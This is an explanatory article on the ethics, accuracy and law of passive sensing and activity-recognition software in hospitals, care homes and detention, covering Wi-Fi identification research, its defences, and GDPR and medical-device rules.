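# Ethical and legal limits on passive sensing for human activity recognition in hospitals, care and places of detention

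## What is passive sensing, and how does software recognise activity from it?

Passive sensing records a person's movement, body signals or presence without requiring them to do anything. The device may be a wristband, a strip under the mattress, a camera or radar unit on the ceiling, or an ordinary Wi-Fi router. Human activity recognition software turns the signals into labels such as "lying", "walking" or "fallen". Hospitals, care homes, psychiatric wards and places of detention combine the two, mostly to alert staff to trouble when none of them is in the room.

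Sensing is passive when the person being monitored does not have to do anything, even if the equipment is active, like a radar unit that transmits all day. A patient who presses a call button chooses when to ask for help and sends only that request. A nurse on a night round looks at patients who did not ask for it, but the look is brief, and patients who are awake can see the nurse and object or ask what the nurse is writing down. A ceiling sensor works day and night whether or not the patient knows about it. In *Falls and Nursing Workload in Hospitalized Older Adults With Delirium*, Eichenbrenner, Glaser and colleagues (2026) tested radar units that look like smoke detectors on a Swiss ward for acutely confused patients. If the operator stores the recordings, someone can later run new software on them and extract facts that nobody was looking for at the time.

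Passive sensing creates a consent problem because the person does nothing that could count as agreement, as they would by pressing a button. The institution therefore has to ask separately and in advance, about data whose later uses are hard to foresee. Lahr, Schulze and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics of Sensor-Based Surveillance of People with Dementia in Clinical Practice*, point out that people can leave a wearable device off, but in a room with a sensor they can only refuse consent or stay out of range. Staying out of range is hardly possible in one's own bedroom and impossible in a cell. They add that in dementia, the need for monitoring rises as the ability to consent falls. On the Swiss ward, no patient could consent to the study, so relatives signed instead.

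### What each setting wants from it

Hospital staff want warning of falls and of declining vital signs. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, a trial protocol, states that nurses on general wards measure pulse, breathing and blood pressure by hand every 4 to 8 hours. It also cites a finding that 59.4% of patients whose heart or breathing stops have at least one abnormal sign in the hours before. A device that measures continuously could catch changes between rounds. *From perception to response*, a review of 32 studies, found that wearables detect abnormalities that routine observations miss, but that their effect on hard clinical outcomes is inconsistent.

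Falls are a concern because of both the fall itself and the "long lie", the time a person spends on the floor before anyone comes. Some systems raise an alarm after a fall to shorten the long lie, and others try to prevent the fall. On the Swiss ward, the software sends a warning to nurses' phones when a confused patient starts to leave the bed.

Night checks in care homes can harm residents by disturbing their sleep. One resident quoted in *Sleep in Residential Aged Care*, an analysis of evidence to an Australian royal commission, described being unable to sleep after staff came in at 11 pm. *Enhancing Quality of Resident Care and Staff Efficiency Through Implementation of Sensors* describes an under-bed sensor that shows staff a resident's vital signs and whether they are in bed, so staff can do a "virtual bed check" from outside the room. Social care services put similar sensors in people's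 own homes. Staff and families interviewed for *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* valued them for revealing long periods of inactivity, long lies after falls and unsafe wandering.

To prevent suicide and self-harm, staff in psychiatric wards, prisons and police cells check on people at risk at set intervals, but a person can come to serious harm between checks. Some English psychiatric wards have installed a system called Oxevision in bedrooms. It uses a fixed infrared camera and software to estimate pulse, breathing and activity. Lahr and colleagues think video might be acceptable for a short time when a patient may self-harm and needs continuous watching, but they find long-term video problematic.

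Recognising self-harm is also technically harder than recognising a fall. KU-HAR, a public collection of phone recordings that researchers use to test activity recognition, covers 18 activities, including push-ups and table tennis but not self-harm. Few people would volunteer to perform self-harm for a recording, and researchers should not ask them to. Software therefore has to rely largely on indirect signs, such as a camera no longer detecting a pulse.

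### The sensors and what each one measures

Wearables measure the person wearing them. An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, and a gyroscope measures how fast the device is turning. Many bands also have an optical sensor, which shines light into the skin and measures how much returns as the blood pulses. *Accuracy of vital sign monitoring using a photoplethysmography upper arm wearable device* compared one such device with reference instruments in patients recovering from surgery. The device was highly accurate for heart and breathing rate and acceptable for blood oxygen.

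Room sensors vary widely in how much detail they record. A door contact is a switch that registers when the door opens or closes. A motion detector responds to a warm body crossing its field. The contact mat in the Swiss study lies on the floor beside the bed and is triggered by a weight of about 10 kg. Pressure-sensitive strips under a mattress distinguish lying from sitting and give a rough estimate of sleep stages. Lahr and colleagues report that 32% of the bed-exit alarms from such strips on one geriatric ward were false. Microphones can pick up a thud or a cry for help, but they unavoidably pick up conversation too.

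Cameras capture the most information. Ordinary and thermal infrared cameras produce images in which a viewer can recognise people, or at least what they are doing. A depth camera also measures the distance to each point. For *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026) installed a depth camera in a Japanese home for people with Parkinson's disease and related conditions. It emits near-infrared light and measures the reflection, so it works in the dark. Software inside the sensor reduces the person to 18 body points and tracks how this stick figure moves.

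Radio sensors work without images or contact. A millimetre-wave radar unit sends out radio waves and measures their echo. The Swiss system works at 60 GHz, a wavelength of 5 millimetres, so even the rise of a breathing chest shifts the echo measurably. Lidar works similarly, using laser pulses. False alarms are a problem for radar too. Lahr and colleagues put them above 50% for fall detection in nursing homes.

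Wi-Fi sensing uses equipment that is already installed. Bodies reflect and absorb the signal between two devices, and the receiver measures how the signal changed, a measurement called channel state information (CSI). Most devices don't give ordinary software access to CSI, but many also send the access point a compressed, unencrypted report of the same kind, called beamforming feedback information (BFI), which allows sensing with unmodified devices. *Path to Diversity* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists localisation, activity recognition and vital-sign monitoring among the uses of Wi-Fi sensing. It also lists weaknesses, including blind spots and a distance resolution no finer than about a metre on standard channels, which makes two people close together hard to tell apart. The paper's claim that Wi-Fi sensing "inherently preserves user privacy" is true in the sense that it takes no pictures,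 but researchers have also identified individuals from radio signals.

### One recognition pipeline, step by step

A wristband's accelerometer might take 50 readings a second. Each reading consists of three numbers, one per axis, in units of g, the strength of gravity. A day of wear therefore produces nearly 13 million numbers. Even when the wrist is still, the accelerometer measures 1 g from gravity, and the way this divides among the axes gives the tilt of the forearm.

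The software first separates gravity from movement. It filters out changes faster than 0.3 cycles a second to isolate gravity, then subtracts gravity from the signal to get the body's own acceleration.

Next the software cuts the stream into windows of 2.56 seconds. At 50 readings a second, each window holds 128 readings per axis, or 384 numbers across the three axes. Each window overlaps the one before by half, so a new one starts every 1.28 seconds, or about 67,500 times a day. The overlap makes a step that is split by the edge of one window more likely to fall whole within the next. These settings come from the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (2012), a widely used public dataset for which 30 volunteers aged 19 to 48 walked, climbed stairs, sat, stood and lay down. They carried a phone at the waist rather than on the wrist, but the arithmetic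 is the same.

Software can then recognise the activity by one of two methods. In the older method, it reduces each window to a short list of features chosen by an engineer. *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods* (Pebrianto, 2026) used 17 features per axis. Fourteen describe the values, such as their mean, spread and extremes, and three describe their rhythm, such as the dominant frequency. Across three axes, this reduces 384 numbers to 51. Steady walking produces a strong rhythm of one or two cycles a second, and sitting produces a spread close to zero. A classifier, such as a large set of decision trees, maps the 51 numbers to an activity. In the newer method, a neural network, a model built from layers of simple adjustable calculations, takes the raw table of 3 by 128 numbers and computes its own features.

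Neither route wins everywhere. Researchers usually score them by F1, which combines precision (the share of the software's "walking" labels that are right) and recall (the share of real walking that it labels as such):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all activities, with each activity counting equally. This matters because people spend most of the day sitting or standing, and software that never recognised lying down could still be right nearly all the time. On KU-HAR, Pebrianto's best tree-based model reached a macro-F1 of 0.857, against 0.828 for the best neural network. On the six activities of the UCI data, the neural networks scored slightly higher.

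Finally, the software has to decide whether the label should trigger an alert. *Beyond Simulated Benchmarks* (Aderinola, D'Ascanio and colleagues, 2026) tested fall detectors as a ward would run them. Every second, the model receives the latest three seconds of movement and estimates the probability of a fall. If the probability passes a threshold, the system raises an alarm and ignores repeats from the same episode. This adds up to 86,400 decisions per patient per day, so a detector that wrongly detected a fall once in 10,000 decisions would raise eight or nine false alarms per patient per day, and around a hundred on a ward of twelve, the size of the Swiss ward.

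### Training and inference

Much of the later argument about privacy depends on distinguishing a model's two phases, training and inference. In training, developers collect windows labelled with the correct activity (the UCI team filmed its volunteers and labelled the recordings by hand), and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its outputs match the labels. This takes recordings from many people, which developers usually pool in one place. In inference, the parameters stay fixed and the model assigns a label to each new window.

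Running a trained model takes little computing power. In *HARENA*, Burzer, King and colleagues (2026) ran 16 neural architectures and three older methods on a phone, a watch and a microcontroller, a tiny chip of the kind found in household appliances. They give three reasons for running models on the device: a server connection is not always available, sending raw signals to a server uses considerable energy, and sending them exposes personal data. Training is harder to move onto the device. One proposal is federated learning, in which each device or site trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a server (Li, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing*).

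A ward that buys a finished model may never contribute recordings to its training. The model still reflects the movements of the people recorded to train it, who are rarely patients.

### Why accuracy drops on frail and ill people

Some of the drop would occur even without illness, because everyone moves a little differently and a model does better on people whose recordings it trained on. This can inflate published results when the same person appears in both training and test data. Pebrianto found that splitting the windows at random, which allows this overlap, raised one network's macro-F1 by 0.033 on the UCI data and by 0.093 on KU-HAR. Across 29 datasets, Burzer and colleagues found a median loss of 15.0 points on people absent from the training data, about three times the typical difference between architectures.

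Models seem to recognise activity less well when the people monitored are older or frailer than those they were trained on. Khayami, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Performance Gap in Human Activity Recognition for Older Adults*, trained models on smartwatch recordings of students and tested them, without adjustment, on two other groups: younger adults doing scripted activities, and 13 people aged 61 to 90 going about a normal week. The model that did best on the older group scored a macro-F1 of 84.4% on the younger adults and 65.1% on the older ones. Another model's F1 for walking fell from 94% to 45%.

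The study does not show that age is the cause. The older group lived freely while the younger one followed instructions. For the younger participants, "walking" was almost entirely leisure walking, while for the older ones it included walking the dog and going round the shops. The older participants also differed more from one another in the vigour and rhythm of their steps. The result is still a concern for care homes, because their residents also live freely and differ from one another.

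Walking aids add to the difficulty because a hand resting on a wheeled frame does not swing, and arm swing is a large part of what a wristband measures when someone walks. Ray, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a Gait Recognition Algorithm for Older Adults Using Mobility Aids*, note that developers often calibrate walking detectors on younger adults, and that the detectors are inaccurate for older people, especially those who use walking aids.

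The problem is worst in fall detection because real falls are so rare. Capturing 100 of them takes an estimated 100,000 days of monitoring, so developers ask healthy volunteers to fall onto mats. Aderinola and colleagues trained six methods on 465 such falls and tested them on 150 real ones, recorded by sensors on 54 mostly older people. Five of the six scored between 0.94 and 0.98 on simulated falls but between 0.37 and 0.62 on real ones. With four of those five, an alarm still usually meant a fall, but they caught fewer than half of the real falls. The real falls covered a wider range of impacts than the staged ones, including softer impacts that the volunteers' data had not prepared the models for. The sixth method, which relied on the size of the impact in g, started lowest but dropped least, from 0.74 to 0.67.

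Camera-based systems have the same problem. In *Fusing Biomechanical and Spatio-Temporal Features for Fall Prediction*, Islam, Al-Hammouri and colleagues (2025) built a system to predict falls from video of the body's posture. Its F1 score fell from 89.0% to 35.9% on people it had not trained on, even though their falls were also simulated. The researchers suspect that the model had learned "intent-to-fall" cues, the small preparations people make when they know they are about to fall.

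Accuracy does not fall on every task. *Human Activity Recognition from Smartphone Sensor Data for Clinical Trials* (2025) reports that a model trained only on healthy people distinguished walking from not walking with over 98% accuracy in people with multiple sclerosis. But that is a coarse distinction, and the participants were recorded doing set activities on request. Kamo and colleagues' depth camera instead monitored people with Parkinson's disease or a related disorder in their own rooms, where it detected 39 of 74 unplanned falls. More than half its alarms were false. Staff reports had picked up only 21 of the 74 falls, so a detector that performs far below its laboratory score may still detect more than the people on duty do.

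The best remedy so far is to train on data from people who resemble the patients. When Aderinola and colleagues trained their six methods on real falls, four reached an F1 of 0.80 or more. Khayami and colleagues got their best result on older adults from a model first trained on unlabelled wrist recordings from the UK Biobank, a health study of about 100,000 adults, nearly half of them 65 or over. An alarm that works for frail people therefore depends on someone first recording many frail people for a long time.

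## What else can the signals reveal about a person?

A recording that helps software detect falls also holds information about who the person is and how they live. Researchers often respond to this concern by pointing out that their sensor has no camera, as Wang and colleagues do for Wi-Fi. They do so even when the system is meant to recognise individuals. *BFId* (Todt, Morsbach and Strufe, 2025) cites nine earlier works that describe identifying people by radio as "privacy-preserving", and another that states it would "not cause any privacy concerns".

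### How a body changes a Wi-Fi signal

A Wi-Fi signal reaches its receiver by many routes at once. Part of it travels straight across the room, and the rest bounces off walls, furniture and people. The receiver picks up the sum of all these copies, which for one frequency f is

H(f) = a₁·e^(−i2πfτ₁) + a₂·e^(−i2πfτ₂) + …

Here a is the strength of a copy and τ is its travel time. The exponential term gives the point each copy has reached in its cycle when it arrives. Copies reinforce each other if they arrive in step and cancel if they arrive out of step.

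A 6 GHz signal has a wavelength of 5 cm. If a person's body reflects a copy a fifth as strong as the direct signal and the two arrive in step, the receiver measures a strength 1.2 times that of the direct signal alone. If the person then moves so that the reflected path grows by 2.5 cm, half a wavelength, the strength drops to 0.8 times. Breathing also changes the strength, because a chest that rises by 5 mm shortens the reflected path by up to 1 cm.

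Wi-Fi receivers have to measure H anyway to correct errors. Each transmission starts with a known pattern, which the receiver compares with what arrived. The result, CSI, is a table of signal strengths and phases for every pair of antennas and every frequency in the channel.

BFI comes from a later addition to Wi-Fi. An access point with several antennas can concentrate its signal on one device, but it first has to know how the signal reaches that device. So it regularly sends a test signal. The device measures H and factors it into three matrices:

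H = U Σ V†

The matrix V holds the directions in which the access point should send. The device compresses the part of V that the access point needs into a short list of angles and sends that list back.

Reading CSI requires modified firmware, which exists for only a few network cards, and Todt and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 6% of devices in use allow it. BFI is unencrypted, so anyone within range can record it with an ordinary laptop and free software, without the network's password. An eavesdropper who records BFI also gets several views of the same room from one spot, because they collect the reports of every device on the network that sends them, whereas recording CSI measures only the route from the access point to their own device.

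An attacker can reconstruct CSI from intercepted BFI even though BFI is compressed. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beamforming Feedback as a Novel Attack Surface for Wi-Fi Physical-Layer Security*, and the reconstructed CSI was good enough to fool systems that use CSI to authenticate people or devices. The attack succeeded over 93% of the time on the first attempt against devices with one antenna, and 73% of the time within five attempts against devices with several antennas.

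### The BFId experiment

Todt and colleagues consider an attacker who leaves one Wi-Fi device within range, without joining the network, and records the BFI of passers-by to tell whether two recordings show the same person. The attacker does not need names but does need some recordings that are already labelled. A phone can supply the label because it transmits a hardware address. The attacker can learn someone's walk on days when they carry their phone and recognise them on a day when they have left it at home, for instance to attend a protest.

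To test this, the researchers recruited 197 people from a student panel in Karlsruhe in November 2024. Each participant walked back and forth through a Wi-Fi field 20 times at their normal pace, which gave 40 recordings. They also walked back and forth ten times in each of four other conditions: with a backpack, with a crate of bottles, through a turnstile and at a faster pace. Antennas recorded CSI and BFI simultaneously from four positions: one in line with the path, two across it (at hip height and at 210 cm) and one in the neighbouring room. Technical faults left usable BFI for 161 people and usable CSI for 170.

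The researchers kept the software simple to test what an attacker without expertise could do. They trained a standard recurrent neural network, a model that reads a sequence step by step, on nearly raw measurements from 80% of the normal walks and tested it on the rest. Using BFI, it identified the right person 99.5% of the time (± 0.38), compared with about 0.6% for guessing.

| Todt and colleagues' results | BFI | CSI |
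|---|---|---|
| Readings per second | about 10 | about 285 |
| Accuracy on normal walking | 99.5% ± 0.38 | 82.4% ± 0.62 |
| Same test, with only a fifth of the walks for training | over 90% | as low as 28% |
| Trained on normal walking, tested with backpack or crate | still reliable | 50–60% |
| Trained on normal walking, tested at fast pace or through turnstile | somewhat lower | about 10% |
| Trained at the position in line with the path, tested at another | under 5% | under 5% |

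The researchers had expected CSI to do better, since BFI is a compressed version of it with far fewer readings. They suggest BFI did better because compression strips out noise and each BFI report contains more values (740, against 212 for the CSI they used). Part of the gap comes from their model. An older method built specifically for CSI beat it on the same CSI recordings, so 82.4% is not the upper limit for CSI.

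A result this high could mean that the model had learned something about the session, such as the position of a chair, rather than about the person. The researchers therefore tested it on recordings of the empty room from just before or after each participant's walks. Its top two predictions included a participant who had walked just before or after the recording only 2.34% of the time, so it was not identifying people from the room itself.

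The experiment leaves several questions open. Participants were 23 years old on average and were told not to wear baggy clothes, skirts or heels. Each person's visit took no more than an hour, so the training and test walks came from the same day, and it is unknown whether the model would recognise them a month later in different shoes. The model also had to choose among the people it had trained on, so it could not identify anyone as a stranger. Recognition collapsed when the researchers trained on one position and tested on another, except between the two antennas across the path, where BFI accuracy passed 25%. Dumé (2025), in *Is your WiFi spying on you?*, reported nearly 100% accuracy "regardless of the recording angle", which is true only if the angle is the same in training and testing.

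Some of these limits would matter less on a ward or in a prison than in a café. The access point stays on the same wall, the same people stay for weeks, and staff know who sleeps where, so labelled recordings, which an outside attacker has to work for, take no extra effort to collect. But patients differ from healthy students, because illness and medication change how people walk, and some patients do not walk at all. There is less evidence on people who keep still. Todt and colleagues list one CSI system that identified 32 standing people with 92% accuracy and another that identified nine seated people with 98.2%. Small groups inflate such figures. When the researchers rebuilt a system whose developers had reported 88.9% accuracy on six people, it reached 69.1% on six and did much worse on larger groups.

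### Detecting whether someone is there

Detecting whether a room is occupied is easier than identifying who is in it, and requires no earlier recordings of the person. *Lend Me Your Beam* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents LeakyBeam, an attack that detects occupancy from outside a building using the BFI that leaks through the walls.

LeakyBeam first checks for movement by measuring how much the BFI reports vary within each group of ten, which covers about a second. Variation well above the usual level means someone is moving. If nothing moves, it checks for breathing, which concentrates the small remaining changes in the signal at one steady frequency. In an empty room, the remaining changes are noise spread over all frequencies.

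The researchers tested eight models of access point in nine layouts, with the recording laptop outside. Each sample lasted 30 seconds, and the room held a moving person, a still person or nobody. LeakyBeam detected 82.7% of the occupied cases and correctly reported 96.7% of the empty ones. Without the breathing test it detected only 57.9% of the occupied cases, because it missed people who sat still.

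Distance made surprisingly little difference up to 20 metres from the building. In a separate test with one access point, accuracy (the average of the two rates) was still 88.3% at that distance, but at 25 metres the laptop could no longer pick up the reports. An attack based on CSI was already no better than guessing at 5 metres. The BFI attack works from farther away because a device inside the building makes the measurement and sends it as digital data, which arrive intact or not at all. A CSI measurement made outside degrades with every wall the signal passes through.

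An outsider learns nothing useful from detecting that somebody is present on a busy ward. The risk is greater for people who receive care at home, especially those who live alone, because a burglar or a violent former partner could learn when they are in. Even there, the attack relies on the Wi-Fi devices staying in place, and a robot vacuum cleaner could be mistaken for a person.

### Movement data from other sensors

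Wristbands and radar units also record traits that differ between people. Burzer and colleagues found that accuracy dropped on unfamiliar people, which shows that accelerometer recordings reflect each wearer's own way of moving. These differences make it harder to build a fall detector, but they help anyone trying to match an unnamed recording to a named one.

*SoK: Secure Human-centered Wireless Sensing* (Sun, Chen and Gong, 2024), a review of 169 papers, lists walking pattern, heart rate and hand gestures among the traits that can identify a person. It describes a system that recognises the occupants of a home by their walk, so that appliances can adjust to each person's preferences. It also rates millimetre-wave and ultra-wideband radar as highly effective for sensing, because their wide bandwidth allows very fine measurement. A ceiling radar can therefore capture more detail than Wi-Fi,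 but its signal fades quickly, so whoever holds the recordings poses a greater risk than an eavesdropper in the car park.

The stick figures from Kamo and colleagues' depth camera leave out the face, skin and clothes but keep posture, stride length and walking speed. Todt and colleagues treat walking speed alone as an important identifying trait. In a care home with a few dozen residents, staff could probably identify many of them from the figures without software.

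These inferences matter most when recordings leave the institution. Staff already know who is in room 12, so they gain nothing from an algorithm that identifies the occupant. A manufacturer or research team that receives the recordings without names could re-identify people if it also held a few labelled recordings of them. Trained models and the updates that sites exchange in federated learning can also leak information about individuals. Todt and colleagues told participants that they would record biometric data, which European law gives special protection in some uses. Although 181 of the 197 participants agreed to sharing, the team releases the recordings only to researchers who ask, because others might draw inferences from them that nobody yet knows are possible.

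### What an activity log gives away

The software produces much of the sensitive information in normal use, without any identification attack. A care home might put a pressure strip under a resident's mattress and a contact sensor on the bathroom door, neither of which records images or sound. The log for one night might show that the resident left the bed at 23:40, 01:15, 02:50 and 04:30, and that the bathroom door opened a minute after each exit. A month of these logs is a record of the resident's toilet use. Sun and colleagues give frequent trips to the toilet as a possible sign of diabetes, but the same pattern could come from a urinary infection or a new water tablet.

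The strip also shows how long the resident lay awake. Two people's weight or two breathing rhythms in one bed show that the resident was not alone, and the movement readings for the same hours may suggest that they had sex. Wi-Fi would be worse at distinguishing two people in one bed because its distance resolution is coarse. Many of these systems also estimate heart rate, which may reveal asthma or heart disease, according to Sun and colleagues.

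Sun and colleagues offer their examples as illustrations and do not measure how often such guesses are right. Wrong guesses can also do harm. A resident whose log wrongly shows a night of wandering may find it hard to persuade staff that they were asleep. The identification attacks make the logs more dangerous because, as Todt and colleagues point out, anyone who can recognise a person from the signal can attach every activity inferred from it to that person.

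### Defences, and what the new Wi-Fi standards do

One group of defences adds random noise to the known pattern at the start of each Wi-Fi transmission, so that eavesdroppers measure a false channel. Either the transmitter or a special reflecting panel in the room can add the noise. According to Todt and colleagues, researchers have built these defences only as prototypes on laboratory radios, mainly to hide people's location from CSI sensing. The noise is likely to slow the network down, and nobody knows whether it would remain after CSI is processed into BFI. Todt and colleagues conclude that no promising defence for real networks exists. Sending BFI less often also helps little, because recognition barely got worse when they discarded a large share of the reports.

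Xiao and colleagues propose scrambling the BFI. The access point applies a random transformation that keeps changing, so the reports that devices send back make no sense to an eavesdropper. The access point can undo the transformation because it knows what it applied. Phones and laptops need no changes, which makes this one of the more practical ideas. *Protecting Human Activity Signatures in Compressed IEEE 802.11 CSI Feedback* (2025) describes a version of the reports with differential privacy and tests it in simulation.

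Encrypting BFI is the obvious remedy, but it requires changing the Wi-Fi standards, which the engineering association IEEE writes. IEEE has recently finished two relevant amendments, 802.11bf on sensing and 802.11bi on privacy.

The first makes sensing an official function of Wi-Fi. When the project began, IEEE named home elderly care and assisted living among its uses. IEEE approved the final text on 28 May 2025 and published it on 26 September (IEEE, 2025). The text sets out how devices tell each other that they can sense, start a measurement session, exchange results and end the session. *SoK: Security Evaluation of Wi-Fi CSI Biometrics* (2025) explains that this lets equipment from different manufacturers exchange CSI in a common format, whereas obtaining CSI used to require modified firmware.

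The finished version of this standard defines protected versions of many sensing messages, including the reports that carry the measurements, which guards them against outsiders. Todt and colleagues' statement that IEEE was planning the standard "without any privacy protections" is therefore too strong for the finished text. However, the contents list has no clause on consent, on notice to the people in the room, or on what the operator may infer about them. Under a general notice at the front, users must consider data privacy and the applicable laws themselves.

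Protecting the sensing messages also does not protect ordinary BFI, which devices send whether or not anyone wants to sense. 802.11bi is meant to do that. In the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *IEEE P802.11-Task Group BI (EPP) Meeting Update*, the group drafting it said it was responding to users' and regulators' concern over personal information such as "location, movements, contacts and activities". By November 2022 the group had agreed to define an encrypted version of the beamforming reports, and Huang, Alexander and colleagues (2022) drafted the wording in *Proposed spec texts for protected version of unicast management frames*. Encryption would be optional, and a device would send unencrypted reports unless both it and the access point supported encryption. IEEE published 802.11bi on 23 October 2026, according to the IEEE 802.11 Working Group's *802.11 Wireless Local Area Networks*.

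If the published amendment follows that draft, hospitals and care homes will not benefit quickly, because they keep equipment for years. BFI from a single old television reveals the movements of everyone near it, even if the other devices in the room are modern. The access point must also be able to read the reports to aim its signal, so encryption does not protect patients or prisoners from what the institution itself can learn.

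### Is sensing without a camera private?

Radio and radar have an advantage over video because a person who opens the file sees only numbers. Anyone who finds a leaked video of a patient undressing can watch it, which humiliates the patient, but a leaked file of CSI is nearly useless to someone who has no labelled recordings from the same room. Todt accepts in the interview with Dumé that security services and criminals have much simpler ways to track people, such as CCTV and video doorbells. For someone who mainly fears that a guard or a nurse will watch them on the toilet, replacing a camera with a radar unit is a large improvement.

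Sensing without a picture protects privacy less than it appears to, because the signals are meant for software, which can extract identity, breathing and daily habits from them. Software may also be able to turn the signals into pictures. Todt and colleagues list a system, CSI2Image, that uses a neural network to reconstruct images from Wi-Fi measurements.

Radio sensing is also worse than a camera in some respects. People know what a camera is for and can see where it points, but they do not suspect a Wi-Fi access point. In a panopticon, prisoners behave as if a guard were always watching because they can never tell whether one is. Todt and colleagues call this situation an "inverse panopticon", because people behave as if nobody were observing them while a system tracks them. Radio also passes through walls, so an access point in a corridor may sense movement in a bathroom, where no hospital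 would install a camera.

The term "camera-free" therefore fairly describes protection against onlookers, but it does not mean that a person is anonymous. Many patients would object to the monitoring itself, so the type of sensor would matter little to them. A resident who does not want staff to know how often they get up at night would have the same objection to a radar unit, a mattress strip or a camera.

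## Which laws govern sensing in a hospital, a care home or a place of detention?

An institution that installs a bedroom sensor must comply with several general laws. In Europe, data protection law covers the recordings, medical-device law covers the equipment if it has a medical purpose, and the EU's AI Act covers the software. The United States has no single equivalent, and a patient's protection there depends largely on who holds the data. Most of these rules depend on what a recording reveals and what the manufacturer and the institution intend to do with it, and few distinguish cameras from radar or Wi-Fi.

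### When an activity label becomes health data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. The United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU, and the articles discussed here are largely the same in both. A sensor that stores a room number instead of a name still produces personal data if staff can look up who sleeps there. Prisons and police forces mostly follow a related law, the Law Enforcement Directive, when they process data to enforce the criminal law.

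Article 4(15) defines health data as personal data about someone's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. The record "out of bed four times between midnight and five" may meet this definition for a care home resident, while the label "walking" does not for a passer-by. The EU's Court of Justice reads such definitions broadly. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024) it held that an online order for a pharmacy-only medicine is health data, even though the customer may be buying it for someone else. In *Meta Platforms* (2023) it held that the special categories keep their protection whether or not the inference is correct or the controller intended to make it. It added that if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at that point, the stricter rules cover the whole set. A mattress strip collects data this way, so a care home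 would be unwise to treat any part of the strip's log as ordinary data. British courts may take these rulings into account but need not follow them.

Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, a movement pattern becomes biometric data when technical processing of someone's body or behaviour makes it possible to identify them uniquely. Article 9 gives it special protection only if the controller processes it in order to identify people. Todt and colleagues trained their Wi-Fi model to tell people apart by their walk, which meets both conditions. The special rule on biometric data would not apply to a fall detector that stored very similar recordings without trying to recognise anyone, even though a thief with a few labelled samples could identify people from those files. This makes little difference to patients, whose recordings usually count as health data anyway, but it leaves visitors and staff less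 well protected.

### Why a care provider needs two justifications

Any processing of personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR. Article 9 also prohibits processing special category data unless one of ten exceptions applies, because such data could expose the person to stigma or discrimination. Lawyers used to disagree about whether an Article 9 exception was enough on its own. In 2023, the Court of Justice held that processing health data requires both an Article 6 basis and an Article 9 exception, in a case about a German medical service that had assessed the fitness for work of one of its own employees.

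Consent can satisfy both articles, but it is poorly suited to institutional care. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and its recitals warn against relying on it where there is a clear imbalance of power. A resident who depends on the home for meals and medication cannot easily refuse. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and a provider that relied on it would then have to switch the sensor off. That provider would also have no valid justification for monitoring a resident who cannot understand the request for consent.

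Care providers usually rely instead on Article 9(2)(h) of the GDPR, which allows processing that is necessary to provide health or social care. The processing must be based on EU or national law or on a contract with a health professional, and someone bound by professional secrecy must be responsible for it. Medical and mental-capacity law determine whether the patient must also agree to the monitoring itself, so a hospital that complies with the GDPR may still need that agreement.

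Under Article 6, a public hospital normally relies on its public task as the legal basis for sensing, and a private care home on its contract with the resident or its legitimate interests. If the provider relies on a public task or legitimate interests, Article 21 lets the resident object, and the provider must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the resident's interests. The resident has no such right if the provider relies on the contract, but the provider must then show that the sensor is necessary for the care the contract promises. Protecting someone's vital interests is a suitable basis for an unconscious patient in an emergency, but it would be hard to use it to justify months of routine night monitoring.

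### Limits on what the institution may collect and keep

Lawful processing must still follow the principles in Article 5. Data minimisation limits the controller to data that are necessary for its purpose. Purpose limitation stops it from reusing those data for an incompatible purpose. A care home that records movement to detect falls may not simply use the same log to check whether night staff made their rounds, or to argue that a resident needs less funded care.

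Minimisation conflicts with the need for long recordings of frail people to train a detector that works for them. A detector already in use needs only the last few seconds of signal, so training and use need separate justifications. The GDPR treats reusing data for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the controller applies safeguards, and its recitals define research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development. It is debatable whether a manufacturer improving its own product counts as a researcher. If it uses the recordings for its own purposes and not just on the care home's instructions, it becomes a controller and needs its own justification under both articles.

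Article 25 requires controllers to build these principles into their systems, when they choose a system and while they run it. By default, a system may process only the data needed for each purpose, which limits how much it collects, how long it keeps the data and who can see them. This gives controllers a strong legal reason to prefer a sensor that processes the signal internally and sends out only an alert. The duty falls on the hospital or care home, and the recitals only encourage manufacturers to help. A small care home cannot redesign a radar unit, but it can refuse to buy one that sends raw recordings to the manufacturer by default.

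Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, such as large-scale processing of special category data. Under European regulators' joint guidelines, any two of nine warning signs are generally enough to require an assessment. Bedroom sensing shows at least four: sensitive data, vulnerable people, systematic monitoring and new technology. A home with 40 residents would therefore generally need an assessment even if its processing is not large-scale.

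The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, set out the risks and explain how the controller will reduce them. Where appropriate, the controller must also seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. If the risk stays high, the controller must consult the regulator before processing starts. The procedure is weakened because the institution that wants the sensor writes the assessment and has no duty to publish it. Fines can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover for breaches of Articles 25 and 35, and €20 million or 4% for breaches of the basic principles or Article 9.

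### When a monitor counts as a medical device

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for one of a list of medical purposes. For diseases, the list includes prevention, prediction and monitoring. For injuries and disabilities, it includes diagnosis and monitoring but not prevention or prediction. A fall is an event that may cause an injury, so manufacturers can argue either way about whether a product sold only to warn staff of a fall is a medical device. A product sold to track patients' breathing clearly is one.

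The risk class determines who checks the product. Manufacturers certify most class I devices themselves, while an independent organisation called a notified body must assess classes IIa, IIb and III. Software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. A ward camera that estimates pulse and breathing for clinical use is therefore at least in class IIa.

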